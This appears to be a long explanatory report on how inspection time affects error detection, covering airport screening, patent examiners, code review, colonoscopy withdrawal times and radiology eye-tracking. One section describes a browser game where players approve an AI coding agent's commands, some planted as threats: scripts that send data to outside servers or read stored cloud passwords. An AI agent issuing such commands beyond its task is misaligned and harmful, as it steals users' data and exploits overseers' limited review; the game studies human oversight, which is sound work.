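If many reviewers see the same planted error, their records can show whether those who caught it took longer, but not whether those who missed it would have caught it with more time. More time may help everyone even if the slowest reviewers do no better than the rest. To measure the effect of time itself, a researcher has to control it, ideally by randomly assigning people longer or shorter limits. Research on inspection in factories, airports and hospitals includes such experiments, as well as studies in which inspectors worked at their own pace.

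### Searching and deciding

Much of this research uses a model associated with Colin Drury, an engineer who studied industrial inspection. The model divides inspection into search and decision. An airport screener makes a search error by never looking at the corner of a bag where a knife is, and a decision error by looking straight at the knife and taking it for a pen. Both errors let the bag through. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, puts the typical error rate of complex inspection tasks at 20% to 30% and describes search as the part people are least likely to do well.

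In the simplest version of the model, search is random. The eye jumps around the image with no memory of where it has been, so every glance has the same small chance of landing on the fault. If a glance lasts a third of a second and has a one in 30 chance of landing on the fault, the mean search time, *τ*, is 10 seconds. The chance that the inspector has still not found the fault after *t* seconds is then close to exp(−*t*/*τ*). Let *d* be the chance that an inspector who finds the fault judges it correctly. The chance of catching it within *t* seconds is

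*P*(*t*) = *d* · (1 − exp(−*t*/*τ*))

The table uses a mean search time of 10 seconds and a *d* of 0.8.

| Time allowed | Chance of finding the fault | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 63% | 51% |
| 20 seconds | 86% | 69% |
| 40 seconds | 98% | 79% |
| 80 seconds | over 99.9% | 80% |

The first 10 seconds add 51 percentage points, the next 10 add 19, and the 20 after that add fewer than 10. Later seconds add less because extra time helps only if the inspector hasn't yet found the fault, and the chance that it is still unfound falls with every second. No amount of time takes the catch rate above 80%, because an inspector who finds the fault still passes it one time in five. A user who doesn't know what a command's options do has a low *d*, which looking at the prompt for longer won't raise, though using the time to look up the options might.

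*Two-component model of security inspection*, by Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger, reports that the random-search version of the model typically fits inspection data well. The paper also allows for time not spent searching, such as deciding and pressing a key, which shifts the whole curve to the right. Real inspectors, however, remember something of where they have looked. If they searched perfectly systematically, the catch rate would rise in a straight line and stop at *d* once they had covered the whole item. Purely random search also cannot be right for experts such as the radiologists in Kundel and Nodine's experiment, who detected about 70% of lesions in a fifth of a second.

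Longer searches also lead to more false alarms, because inspectors find more harmless things that look like faults. See and colleagues note that too little time leads to missed defects and too much leads to false alarms.

Ghylin and colleagues fitted the model to 416 airport screeners who each judged 40 X-ray images of bags, half of them containing a bomb. On average, the model accounted for about 80% of the variation in the hit and false-alarm curves. See and colleagues report a good fit across 11 data sets, with a correlation above 0.8 in all but one. These results support the model less than they appear to, because the screeners chose when to answer, and Ghylin and colleagues built each curve by counting how many correct answers had come in by a given second. Any curve made this way rises and then levels off. It does not show how many bombs the screeners would have found if stopped after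 five seconds.

### Experiments that set the time

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) randomly assigned novices to a limit of 5 or 10 seconds per bag and analysed results from 45 of them. Participants saw each X-ray for a fifth of a second, then uncovered it piece by piece with the mouse while looking for a gun or a knife.

Participants given 10 seconds per bag judged 90.4% of bags correctly, compared with 83.7% for those given 5 seconds. Most of the difference came from missed weapons. The 10-second group found about 94% of the weapons and the 5-second group about 84%. Some of the misses may be cases in which time ran out, because the experiment counted a missing answer as "no weapon".

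If the model holds, these two catch rates imply a mean search time of about 2.4 seconds and a ceiling of about 96%. A 20-second limit would then have added less than two percentage points. Two results are not enough to test a formula with two unknowns, so this is only a rough indication of how quickly extra time would have stopped helping.

The mouse records show that when a bag held no weapon, the 5-second group uncovered less of it before answering than the 10-second group did, and moved faster over what they did uncover. They also relied more on expectations about where a weapon would be. In each half of the experiment, 70% of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image. The 10-second group did equally well wherever the weapon was, but the 5-second group was 4.8 percentage points less accurate when it was in another quarter. If the same holds for other kinds of review, hurrying reduces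 accuracy most when a fault is in an unexpected place, such as a configuration file in a change that is supposed to affect only the page layout.

For half of the bags, participants also had advice from an automated aid that was right 85% of the time. It showed a red or green signal before each image, and nearly all its errors were false alarms. On bags without a weapon, people stopped searching sooner when they had the aid. Their overall accuracy was slightly lower with it (86.3%) than without it (88.3%), which is unsurprising, since the aid was less accurate than they were on their own. Rieger and colleagues expected that time pressure might make people depend on the aid more, as in earlier experiments, but saw no sign of it. They point out that the earlier experiments used much tighter time limits and more reliable aids. The result therefore gives little reassurance about hurried people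 checking a machine that is usually more accurate than they are.

Tighter time limits do not always reduce accuracy. In *The effects of pacing on complex decision-making inspection performance* (1986), 12 people sorted a simulated product into four quality grades under six pacing conditions, and their accuracy held up despite considerable differences in pace. This is consistent with the model. In the example above, cutting the time from 80 seconds to 40 lowers accuracy by about one percentage point, while cutting it from 20 to 10 lowers it by 19. Pacing would therefore have almost no effect if the task needed little search or if even the fastest pace left plenty of time. The experiment was also small enough to miss a moderate loss of accuracy. Heart rate variability, an index of mental effort, did respond to the pacing, so people may have kept up their accuracy by working harder, which they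 might not manage for a whole shift.

Other factory research does find that speed affects accuracy. *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* (1973) describes seven studies with similar results whatever the product, and identifies speed as a major determinant of accuracy.

In a pilot experiment published in 2015, five radiologists each read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and another 12, of similar difficulty, at twice that speed. They made 6 major misses in 60 cases at normal speed and 16 in 60 at the faster speed (p = 0.032), and four of the five did worse when hurried. Because the researchers measured each radiologist's usual pace first and assigned the scans at random, differences in skill cannot explain the result. But the radiologists may also have done worse because the faster pace was unfamiliar, so the experiment does not show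 that a radiologist who always reads that fast misses as much.

Five readers is also a very small sample. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* includes Muroff and Berlin's objection that many articles on reading speed rely on few radiologists and cases. They accept such studies as pilots but not as a basis for conclusions about radiologists in general.

### Patent examiners with half the hours

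The US Patent Office is the best source of evidence on a much larger scale, from people doing their ordinary jobs. It allots each examiner a set number of hours per application, based on the technology and the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion cuts the allotment by 10% to 15%. For compound tools, a GS-7 examiner gets 19.7 hours and a GS-14 examiner gets 10.2.

In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, Frakes and Wasserman used these promotions to study what happens when reviewers get less time. They analyzed more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012 and compared each examiner's decisions at different grades, so the results do not depend on whether lenient examiners are more likely to reach senior grades. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technology group, so senior examiners are unlikely to have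 received better ones.

An examiner's grant rate rose by 18.6 percentage points between pay grades GS-7 and GS-14, or by 10.3 points after controlling for years of experience. Overall, examiners granted 68% of applications.

Examiners grant more applications when they have less time because the burden of proof is on them. The law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who stops searching before finding a reason to refuse it has to grant it. Code review usually works in a similar way, since a reviewer who stops before finding a problem has no reason to hold up the change.

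The examiners' work changed as this explanation predicts. Obviousness, the most time-consuming ground for refusal, fell by about 5 percentage points as a share of their rejections, from an average of 45%. Showing that an invention was an obvious step often means piecing together several earlier documents. In the patents they granted, the share of cited earlier work found by the examiner rather than the applicant also fell by about 5 points, though only by 2 after accounting for experience.

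A higher grant rate does not by itself mean more mistakes, because examiners with plenty of time might have been refusing good applications. Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. Patents granted by GS-14 examiners were 7 percentage points less likely to have succeeded at both foreign offices than patents granted by GS-7 examiners. The foreign offices also make mistakes, so this is a rough measure of quality, but it suggests that the GS-14 examiners were making worse decisions, not just more generous ones.

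Promotion brings examiners a raise as well as a change in their allotted hours, and the last two promotions also let them sign off on more of their own work. Grant rates might therefore have risen because examiners became careless once nobody was checking. But Frakes and Wasserman point out that grant rates also rose at the earlier promotions, where formal supervision stayed the same. The rates also jumped at each promotion and eventually fell while the examiner remained at that grade, whereas growing carelessness should have kept pushing them up. Frakes and Wasserman concede that supervisors may informally check less as examiners rise, which could explain some of the increase. It would not easily explain why refusals for obviousness, which take the longest, declined most.

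They estimate that if every examiner had the hours of a GS-7, the office would issue about 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year.

### When inspectors choose their own pace

Frakes and Wasserman measured the time examiners were allowed rather than the time they took, but review logs usually contain only the time taken. Ghylin and colleagues recorded how long their screeners spent on each image. Some of the screeners had averaged 88 sessions on a computer program that teaches people to recognise threats in X-ray images.

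| Mean time | Bomb found | Bomb missed | Harmless bag passed | Harmless bag stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained screeners | 9.1 seconds | 9.5 seconds | 10.0 seconds | 9.4 seconds |
| Trained screeners | 5.7 seconds | 8.9 seconds | 8.4 seconds | 9.5 seconds |

Trained screeners found bombs faster than untrained ones and were much better at telling bags with bombs from bags without. They scored 0.87, against 0.58 for untrained screeners, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers do not appear to have assigned the training at random, but differences in age, gender and time in the job did not explain the gap.

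Screeners took about as long to pass a bag with a bomb in it as to pass a harmless one (p = 0.16). In both cases they searched for their usual time, found nothing and moved on, so a log of approval times would not distinguish misses from correct approvals. They were quicker when they caught a bomb, because finding it ended the search. A supervisor who treated long times as a sign of care would therefore have rated the trained screeners' misses as more careful than their catches.

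Studies that compare slower inspectors with faster ones disagree. In the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996), 12 airline inspectors each spent two days on ten inspection tasks, mostly involving a Boeing 737. Those who took longer across all the tasks tended to do better, as did those with more aviation experience. Flight Safety Foundation (1996) describes a study by Thackray that found no relationship between speed and accuracy in simulated inspections. With 12 people, one or two very thorough inspectors could have produced the pattern in the first study. Neither study controlled how fast inspectors worked, so their results don't contradict experiments that set the pace.

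In radiology, scans with errors can even take longer than scans without them. Yee, in *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume*, reports a study led by Vladimir Ivanovic in which errors on brain and spine scans were associated with longer reading times and busier shifts. The article presents the errors as the cause of the delay, but it seems more likely that complicated scans both take longer and cause more errors. A smaller comparison, in AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?*, found almost no difference in time. CT reports with a discrepancy took 25.8 minutes on average, and control reports took 25.0. There were only 27 CT exams, and the times varied so much that the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect of speed.

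Software engineers often control for the size of the item by measuring lines reviewed per hour instead of total time. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs (371 and 246) written under the Personal Software Process, in which developers review their own work before testing it. Review rate was a significant factor in how many defects the developers removed, even after accounting for developer ability. At the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or slower, reviews found more than half of the defects in code and nearly two thirds of those in designs.

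The recommended pace works out to at least 18 seconds a line. The reviewer in the earlier invented example scrolled through three files, 600 lines in total, in 45 seconds. At the recommended pace, that would take at least three hours. Even at that pace, developers missed a large share of the defects in their code, though the overall figure does not show whether they failed to look at the faulty lines or looked and saw nothing wrong.

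Developers chose their own review rate, so the finding does not show that slower review would have caught more defects. Adjusting for ability removes one alternative explanation, but developers may also have slowed down to record or fix the defects they found. Given the experiments with bags and scans, at least part of the association is probably a real effect of time.

### Faults that more time on the prompt would not reveal

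Permission prompts are an unusual case for the search-and-decision model. A typical command is only a few words long and visible all at once, so searching it takes a second or two, but the information the reviewer needs may be outside the prompt.

In Alex Wauters's browser game, players approve or deny an AI coding agent's commands against the clock. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, published on scalex.dev, reports 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays. The average player missed one threat in three. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the disk, but 35% of commands that reached outside the task, such as one that reads stored passwords for a cloud account.

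The command players missed most often was "npm run analyze", which 64.7% approved. It looks harmless because it only tells the computer to run whatever script the project has stored as "analyze". In the game, the agent's history just above the prompt showed that this script would send data to an outside server. Players missed the three threats of this kind 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that steal data or run hostile code.

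Players who never read the history made a search error, and a few more seconds might have helped them. Those who read it without realising what the script did made a decision error, and would probably have given approval even with more time. In real work the history might not show the script, because the agent could have changed it an hour earlier. The developer would then have to open the file, because looking at the prompt for longer would not reveal what the script does.

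We cannot tell from the game how much time pressure contributed, because nobody played a version without the clock. The players were volunteers with nothing at stake. They also knew that threats were coming, and about 34% of the commands they saw were threats, so their miss rate is a poor guide to ordinary work, where threats are rare. Some caught threats by blocking nearly everything. Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Players blocked one routine command, which clears old build files, 45% of the time. The miss rate rose towards the end of a game, possibly because players were tired or because they rushed to fit in a few more commands before time ran out.

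Better information can improve accuracy without adding time. In the FAA's experiment, some inspectors used their job cards, the written instructions for each task, only to see which area to inspect. Others used them to work out where flaws were likely. The FAA lists the use of job cards among the main factors associated with performance. Knowing where to look shortens the model's mean search time *τ*. Training can shorten it too, and can also raise the ceiling *d* by teaching people what a threat looks like. This may be why speed and accuracy sometimes appear to conflict and sometimes improve together. *The speed—accuracy trade-off in industry* (1994) attributes the apparent contradiction to different types of intervention. A better job card changes the curve that relates time to accuracy, whereas telling inspectors to hurry moves them to a faster, less accurate point on the same curve.

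### How much time is worth spending

Because returns diminish, there is a point at which another second of inspection costs more than it saves. *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* works out the best speed by balancing the cost of time against the cost of errors. A simplified version, which ignores false alarms, is easy to derive. Let *b* be the share of items that are faulty, *m* the cost of missing a fault and *k* the cost of a second of the reviewer's time. An extra second is worth spending as long as the fault it might catch is worth more than the second itself, and the two are equal when

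*k* = *b* · *m* · (*d*/*τ*) · exp(−*t*/*τ*)

which gives a best time of

*t* = *τ* · ln(*bmd* / *kτ*)

Suppose a second of the reviewer's time costs 2 cents, a missed fault costs $1,000, and *τ* and *d* are 10 seconds and 0.8 as before. The reviewer should then spend about 21 seconds on each item if one in 500 is faulty and about 14 seconds if one in 1,000 is. If only one in 4,000 is faulty, the reviewer should spend no time, because checking would cost more than it saves. A reviewer who speeds up after hundreds of safe items may therefore be responding sensibly to how rare faults are, at least if misses cost little.

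When a miss costs $1 million, the best review time at a rate of one fault in 4,000 rises from zero to 69 seconds. The reviewer would then catch almost exactly 80% of the faults, and spending longer would not catch the other 20%. To catch those, the organisation would have to raise *d*, for example by showing the contents of a script next to the command that runs it.

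## Colonoscopy withdrawal time as a measured and mandated inspection time

Knowing how long an inspection should take is only useful if an organisation can get people to inspect for that long. Doctors who screen for bowel cancer have tried to do this for about twenty years, and have counted what they found. In a colonoscopy, the doctor pushes a flexible tube with a camera through the colon to its far end, the cecum, then slowly withdraws it while inspecting the colon in detail. The doctor mainly looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, and removes any they find.

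Withdrawal time runs from when the camera leaves the cecum to when it leaves the body. It is closer to active review time than most durations in software logs, because the doctor can't inspect the colon elsewhere or beforehand, as a software reviewer can with a command. A pathologist confirms which growths are adenomas, so the clinic can calculate each doctor's adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one. Adenomas are common enough that a few hundred exams give a usable rate, whereas dangerous commands are too rare for that. *Key quality indicators in colonoscopy* (Rex, 2023) reports that each additional percentage point in the detection rate is associated with 3% fewer cancers after colonoscopy.

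A single exam does not show how many adenomas the doctor missed, so the detection rate is not a catch rate. A poor performer can believe they are excellent, because doctors see only the growths they find. Estimating how many they miss takes a second exam straight after the first. Rex describes a 1997 study of this kind in which doctors missed 24% of adenomas overall, and individual doctors missed between 17% and 48%. The two doctors who missed the fewest took at least eight minutes on average to withdraw from a normal colon. In 2002, largely on that basis, a US task force recommended that withdrawal take 6 to 10 minutes on average.

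### Slower doctors found more

*Colonoscopic withdrawal times and adenoma detection during screening colonoscopy* (Barclay, Vicari and colleagues, 2006) covers 2,053 first-time screening exams by 12 experienced gastroenterologists in one private practice. The doctors' average withdrawal times ranged from 3.1 to 16.8 minutes, and their detection rates from 9.4% to 32.7%. Doctors who averaged six minutes or more found growths in 28.3% of patients, compared with 11.8% for the faster doctors. The slower doctors also found advanced growths, the kind most likely to become cancer, in more patients (6.4% against 2.6%).

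Removing a growth takes time, so a doctor who finds many will have longer exams for that reason alone. Barclay and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating each doctor's average only from exams in which the doctor removed nothing. The difference in times therefore reflects how long the doctors spent looking. But the study included only 12 doctors, and they chose their own pace. A thorough doctor may be slow because they look behind every fold of the colon, in which case telling a careless doctor to slow down might achieve little.

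### Asking doctors to slow down

*Effect of institution-wide policy of colonoscopy withdrawal time* (Sawhney et al., 2008) tested a policy at a hospital that asked all 42 of its endoscopists (doctors who perform colonoscopies) to spend at least seven minutes on withdrawal. Over 23,910 exams, compliance rose from 65% to almost 100%, but the number of polyps found per exam did not increase significantly from its starting level of 0.48. Polyps are growths of any kind, including harmless ones, but the study also found no significant increase when it looked at small, medium and large polyps separately.

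In the same year, Barclay's practice reported much better results from a policy that combined a minimum of eight minutes with specific inspection techniques (Barclay, Vicari and Greenlaw, 2008, *Effect of a time-dependent colonoscopic withdrawal protocol on adenoma detection*). According to NEJM Journal Watch, doctors were to spend two minutes on each segment of the colon. The share of patients with a growth detected rose from 23.5% in the 2,053 earlier exams to 34.7% in 2,325 new ones. Doctors who still averaged under eight minutes found growths in 23.3% of patients, while those who averaged eight minutes or more found them in 37.8%. The practice introduced the minimum time and the techniques together, so the study cannot show which of them helped.

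In *Monitoring colonoscopy withdrawal time significantly improves the adenoma detection rate* (2016), Vavricka, Sulz and colleagues changed only whether doctors knew they were being timed. For four and a half months, nurses at a Swiss university hospital secretly timed seven experienced gastroenterologists with a stopwatch. The hospital then told the doctors and kept timing them for another four and a half months.

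| | Secret timing | Open timing |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 355 | 203 |
| Median withdrawal time, nothing removed | 4.5 minutes | 7.3 minutes |
| Share of those exams under six minutes | 85.3% | 13% |
| Adenoma detection rate | 21.4% | 36.0% |

All the doctors switched from the first condition to the second at the same time, so something else that changed then could have caused the rise. The mix of sexes does not explain it, because the second group contained fewer men, who tend to have more adenomas. The second phase lasted as long as the first but included 43% fewer patients. If the clinic was less busy, the doctors would have found it easier to slow down.

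The doctors may also have looked more carefully once they knew they were being timed. In a statistical model that included withdrawal time, awareness of the timing was still the strongest predictor of finding an adenoma. But the same model associated longer exams with fewer adenomas when the doctor removed nothing, which suggests it could not fully separate the effects of time and awareness. Better evidence comes from a study Rex describes that recorded colonoscopies on video, first secretly and then openly. It found that doctors generally knew how to examine a colon well but did not always do so when they thought nobody was checking.

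### Trials that assigned the time

Two kinds of randomised trial have tested the effect of time more directly. In a trial published in 2017, four expert endoscopists examined 200 patients. The first withdrawal took either three or six minutes, and each patient then had a second, six-minute withdrawal, which revealed some of what the first had missed. Of the adenomas they eventually found, the endoscopists had missed 48% after a three-minute first withdrawal and 23% after a six-minute one.

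These results fit the random-search model well. If three minutes leave 48% of adenomas unfound, another three should leave 48% of those, or 23% of the total. The true shares were probably higher, because the second look must have missed some adenomas too. If it had the same chance of finding each remaining adenoma as a first six-minute look, the doctors missed about 57% in three minutes and 30% in six. Both looks would miss adenomas that a doctor cannot recognise, so neither figure includes them.

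The adenoma detection rate barely differed between the groups, at 39.2% and 40.6%. Veeva's *Comparison of adenoma detection miss rates at colonoscopy*, the trial's registry entry, had predicted that a three-minute withdrawal would lead to an unacceptably low detection rate as well as a high miss rate. The detection rate counts a patient once, however many adenomas the doctor finds, so a hurried doctor who finds one and misses two scores as well as a doctor who finds all three. The number of adenomas found per patient fell from 0.80 to 0.55, a drop that a clinic monitoring only the detection rate would have missed when it halved the withdrawal time.

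*Impact of 9-Minute Withdrawal Time on the Adenoma Detection Rate* (Zhao et al., 2022) randomly assigned 1,027 patients to a six- or nine-minute withdrawal and used a timer to adjust the speed. The adenoma detection rate was 27.1% with six minutes and 36.6% with nine. It rose most among less experienced doctors, from 23.5% to 36.8%. In the proximal colon, the part nearest the cecum, it rose from 11.9% to 21.4%.

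A later trial by Zhao's group gave 733 people two exams each, one of nine minutes and one of six, in random order. According to Physician's Weekly, doctors missed 14.5% of adenomas when the nine-minute exam came first and 36.6% when the six-minute exam did. The design exaggerates the difference a little, because a longer second exam finds more of what the first one missed, but the result still agrees with the other two trials. Doctors in all these trials almost certainly knew how long they were taking, but they were observed in both groups, so observation alone does not explain the differences.

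### Why a policy can fail when assigned time works

Technique is the usual explanation for why the seven-minute policy failed. The colon has many folds, and an adenoma behind one stays hidden however long the doctor looks at the near side. Yang, Quan and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive factors for adenoma detection rates*, had an experienced gastroenterologist score 130 videos of nine doctors without knowing whose they were. How carefully the doctors looked behind folds accounted for 64% of the variation in their detection rates, and how carefully they inspected the cecum accounted for 79%. Total withdrawal time accounted for 38%, and time spent in the cecum for 34%. With nine doctors these percentages are rough, but the two cecum figures are useful because they separate how well a doctor inspected a place from how long the doctor spent there.

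Yang and colleagues mention a concern that doctors "play to the clock" by slowing down to reach the target without inspecting any better. A doctor who has rushed through most of the colon can still reach seven minutes by lingering near the end. That might explain why a minimum total time failed while Zhao and colleagues' timer, which controlled the speed during withdrawal, succeeded. Other attempts to control the pace have worked less well. One study is titled *Segmental withdrawal during screening colonoscopy does not increase adenoma detection rate*, and *Assessment of Colonoscopy Skill Using Machine Learning to Measure Quality* (Wittbrodt, Klug and colleagues, 2024) cites a test of a withdrawal "speedometer" that did not improve quality.

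Poor technique is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The less experienced doctors in the nine-minute trial gained the most from the extra minutes, when they should have gained little if extra time were worthless without better technique.

The doctors' initial speed also matters. At Sawhney's hospital, 65% of exams already took seven minutes or more, so most required no change under the policy. The Swiss doctors had much more room to improve. Two other studies recorded withdrawal times without setting a minimum and found no significant improvement among doctors who were already slow. In *Effect of simply recording colonoscopy withdrawal time* (2010), doctors averaged 11 minutes in normal screening exams once recording began. In *Effect of quality metric monitoring and colonoscopy performance* (2016), six doctors at a veterans' hospital in Pittsburgh averaged more than nine minutes.

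| Change | Pace of the doctors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-minute policy | 65% of exams already long enough | No significant rise in polyps per exam |
| Eight minutes plus technique | Averages from 3.1 to 16.8 minutes beforehand | Patients with a growth rose from 23.5% to 34.7% |
| Open timing in Switzerland | Median of 4.5 minutes beforehand | Patients with an adenoma rose from 21.4% to 36.0% |
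| Recording only, 2010 | Average of 11 minutes afterwards | Patients with a polyp rose from 37.7% to 41.2% (not significant) |
| Recording only, Pittsburgh | Average of over 9 minutes afterwards | Patients with an adenoma fell from 46.4% to 42.6% (not significant) |

The pattern fits diminishing returns, but five studies with different doctors, patients and measures can't establish it. *Targeting Withdrawal Time to 6 Minutes can Increase Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Hsieh, Tseng and Chou, 2009) adds a little more support, from a single endoscopist who found more polyps after aiming for a six-minute withdrawal.

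A study can also miss a real improvement because it is too small. The Pittsburgh study's sample size calculation gave 252 patients in each phase as enough to detect a rise from 25% to 27.5%, but the standard formula for comparing two groups gives nearly 4,900. The study's detection rates came from about 235 screening exams before the recording and 298 after it, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 12 percentage points or more. Its failure to find an effect is therefore weak evidence on whether recording time helps.

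Sawhney and colleagues had far more exams, but the effect they were looking for may have been tiny. In the nine-minute trial, three extra minutes raised the number of polyps found per exam by about 22%, from 0.9 to 1.1. If the policy had added three minutes to the 35% of exams that were too short, the hospital's average should have risen from 0.48 polyps to about 0.52, which would probably have been detectable in nearly 24,000 exams. If it had added only one minute to each of those exams, the average would have risen to about 0.49, which is easy to miss. Small changes in already adequate times could therefore explain the result, even if no doctor prolonged exams just to meet the time requirement.

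### Times that exist only on paper

Compliance can also rise without any change in how long the exam takes, especially when doctors report their own times. *Man Vs Machine* (Bhandari, Hlaing and Phan, 2021) compared doctors' reports with times calculated from the timestamp on the last image of the cecum. In 9,960 exams without polyps, doctors reported an average of 10.8 minutes, while the average calculated from the images was 8.8. An error of that size would make a five-minute exam appear to meet a seven-minute minimum.

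*A prospective study evaluating an artificial intelligence-based system for withdrawal time measurement* (Kafetzis, Sodmann and colleagues, 2025) compared the withdrawal times doctors reported with a frame-by-frame analysis of the video. Withdrawal actually took less than six minutes in 25 of the 126 exams, excluding time spent removing growths and taking samples, and doctors overestimated the time in 88% of those 25. Video-analysis software had about half the doctors' average error across all exams (2.2 minutes against 4.2), but was no more accurate than the doctors in exams where they had removed or sampled nothing.

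False reporting is a less convincing explanation for the seven-minute policy because, according to Vavricka and colleagues, a nurse recorded the exact time at Sawhney's hospital. When nurses openly timed the Swiss doctors, the doctors' estimates were close, with a median of 7 minutes against a measured 7.3. The larger errors in the other studies may mostly be poor guesses by people who had no reason to watch the clock.

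Monitoring may distort other records too. In the last phase of the Pittsburgh study, doctors learned that the hospital would also monitor their detection rates and pay a bonus for rates above 25%. The share of patients whose bowel preparation the doctors rated adequate fell from 57% to 50%, although patients received the same preparation as before. Doctors can blame a poorly cleaned colon for finding little, and the study raises the question of whether they changed their threshold for calling one inadequate. The bonus gave them little reason to improve, since their detection rates across the study ranged from 31% to 59%.

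### Counting only the time with a clear view

Even an accurate withdrawal time includes periods when the doctor can see very little, because the lens is against the wall of the colon, the image is blurred or stool is in the way. Wittbrodt and colleagues trained software to recognise frames clear enough to show a polyp. In a test on 50 exams, the view was clear for a median of only 46% of the withdrawal time. Clear-view time is a part of withdrawal time, roughly as active review time is a part of the decision time recorded in a software log.

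In *Artificial intelligence–assisted real-time monitoring of effective withdrawal time during colonoscopy*, Lui, Ko and colleagues (2024) tested whether a similar measure, "effective withdrawal time", predicts detection better than ordinary withdrawal time does. They divided 350 recorded withdrawals into five groups by effective withdrawal time. Doctors found adenomas in 10% of patients in the lowest group and 85.7% in the highest. When an exam that found an adenoma was paired at random with one that didn't, the exam that found one had the longer effective time in 80% of pairs, compared with 70% for ordinary withdrawal time.

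Some of that association may arise because a doctor who finds an adenoma usually stops to examine it, which adds clear footage to the recording. Lui and colleagues also analysed recordings without asking anyone to change how they worked. A doctor told to increase their effective time might not find more adenomas, because they could do it by keeping the camera pointed at the same clean stretch of wall.

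The definition of a clear view also varies between systems. *Advances in Artificial Intelligence for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, a 2026 review, describes a system by Li and colleagues that requires good lighting and visible detail in the colon's lining. Detection was 36% in exams with at least 90 seconds of such footage and 20% in the rest. Wittbrodt and colleagues' software counted a median of nearly four minutes of clear view, so a minimum set for one system would not suit the other.

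### The eight-minute target

In 2024, US guidelines raised the recommended minimum average withdrawal time from six minutes to eight. Rex (2024) explains in *ASGE/ACG Quality Task Force Updates Quality Indicators for Colonoscopy* that the target applies to normal exams of people aged 45 or older. Because the target is an average, a doctor can meet it while hurrying through some exams. Schoenfeld (2024) says in *Quality Indicators for Colonoscopy* that the change rested partly on randomised trials showing that more time increases detection.

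The guidelines' priority measures for every doctor to track include the adenoma detection rate, which should be at least 35%, but not withdrawal time. The 2015 guidelines had already favored the detection rate because studies that lengthened withdrawal had not consistently found more adenomas. They suggested checking withdrawal time when a doctor's detection rate was low, since short times could help explain the missed adenomas.

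Doctors could also game detection rates by looking less carefully after finding one adenoma, since finding more would not improve the score. Rex knows of only one clear case of this, and attributes it to US payment rules, under which doctors are generally paid only for the first polyp they remove.

More recent evidence suggests that eight minutes is not a natural threshold. *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection*, a study of 31,780 exams published in August 2026, found that detection rose continuously with time. The odds of finding an adenoma were 14% higher for each extra minute, but the recorded times included time spent removing growths. An earlier study by Desai and colleagues, which subtracted the time spent on removal and cleaning, found a rise of 6% a minute, up to about 13 minutes. The two studies also had different patients, but removal time probably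 explains part of the difference between their results.

*Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a July 2026 review, still gives six minutes as the international minimum withdrawal time and eight or more as the target. It cites evidence that some doctors achieve high detection rates with short withdrawals, while weaker ones need 11 to 14 minutes. A single minimum would therefore be too long for some doctors and too short for others.

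In a 2026 trial in Japan, guiding doctors' gaze raised the adenoma detection rate without making exams significantly longer. The American Gastroenterological Association's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate* reports that 18 endoscopists examined 400 patients, half of them with an eye tracker that sounded a high tone when the doctor looked towards the edges of the screen and a low tone otherwise. The detection rate was 53.3% with guidance and 39.2% without it, while observation times averaged 8.4 and 8 minutes respectively. The guidance did not increase the detection of advanced adenomas, and it helped only doctors who had seldom looked at the edges before.

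## How radiologists' eye movements sort missed lesions into three kinds of error

The Japanese colonoscopy trial suggests that some doctors miss adenomas because they rarely look towards the edges of the screen. An eye tracker can detect this habit, which withdrawal time doesn't measure. Radiology researchers have used eye trackers since the 1970s to study why a reader (the person interpreting an image) fails to report a particular lesion, such as a tumour.

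The method needs images in which the researchers already know where the lesions are. An eye tracker records the reader's gaze position on the screen many times a second, and software groups these positions into fixations, the brief pauses in which the eye takes in detail. Manning, Barker-Mill and colleagues (2006), in *Time-dependent observer errors in pulmonary nodule detection*, count a fixation when the gaze stays within one degree of visual angle (about a centimetre on a screen 60 centimetres away) for at least 100 milliseconds. The researchers then draw a region around each lesion and add up the durations of the fixations inside it, which gives the lesion's dwell time.

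Dwell time determines how a missed lesion is classified. A miss with no fixation in the region is a search error. A miss with a short dwell time is a recognition error, on the theory that the reader looked at the lesion but did not distinguish it from its surroundings. A miss with a long dwell time is a decision error, because the reader presumably noticed something and decided not to report it.

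The table classifies three invented misses, using a region that extends 2.8 degrees from the lesion and a cut-off of 600 milliseconds.

| Missed lesion | Fixations near it | Dwell time in the region | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One of 300 ms, 4 degrees away | 0 ms | Search |
| B | One of 250 ms, 1 degree away | 250 ms | Recognition |
| C | Four of 300 ms, all within 2 degrees | 1,200 ms | Decision |

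The reader's report would omit all three lesions, and the total reading time would not show which ones the reader had looked at.

### What a long look means

The region and cut-off in the example come from a study by Kundel, Nodine and Carmody (1978), as Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019) describe it in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*. Radiologists searched chest X-rays for lung nodules, small round spots that can be cancer. About 30% of their misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors, so they had apparently looked at most of the nodules they missed.

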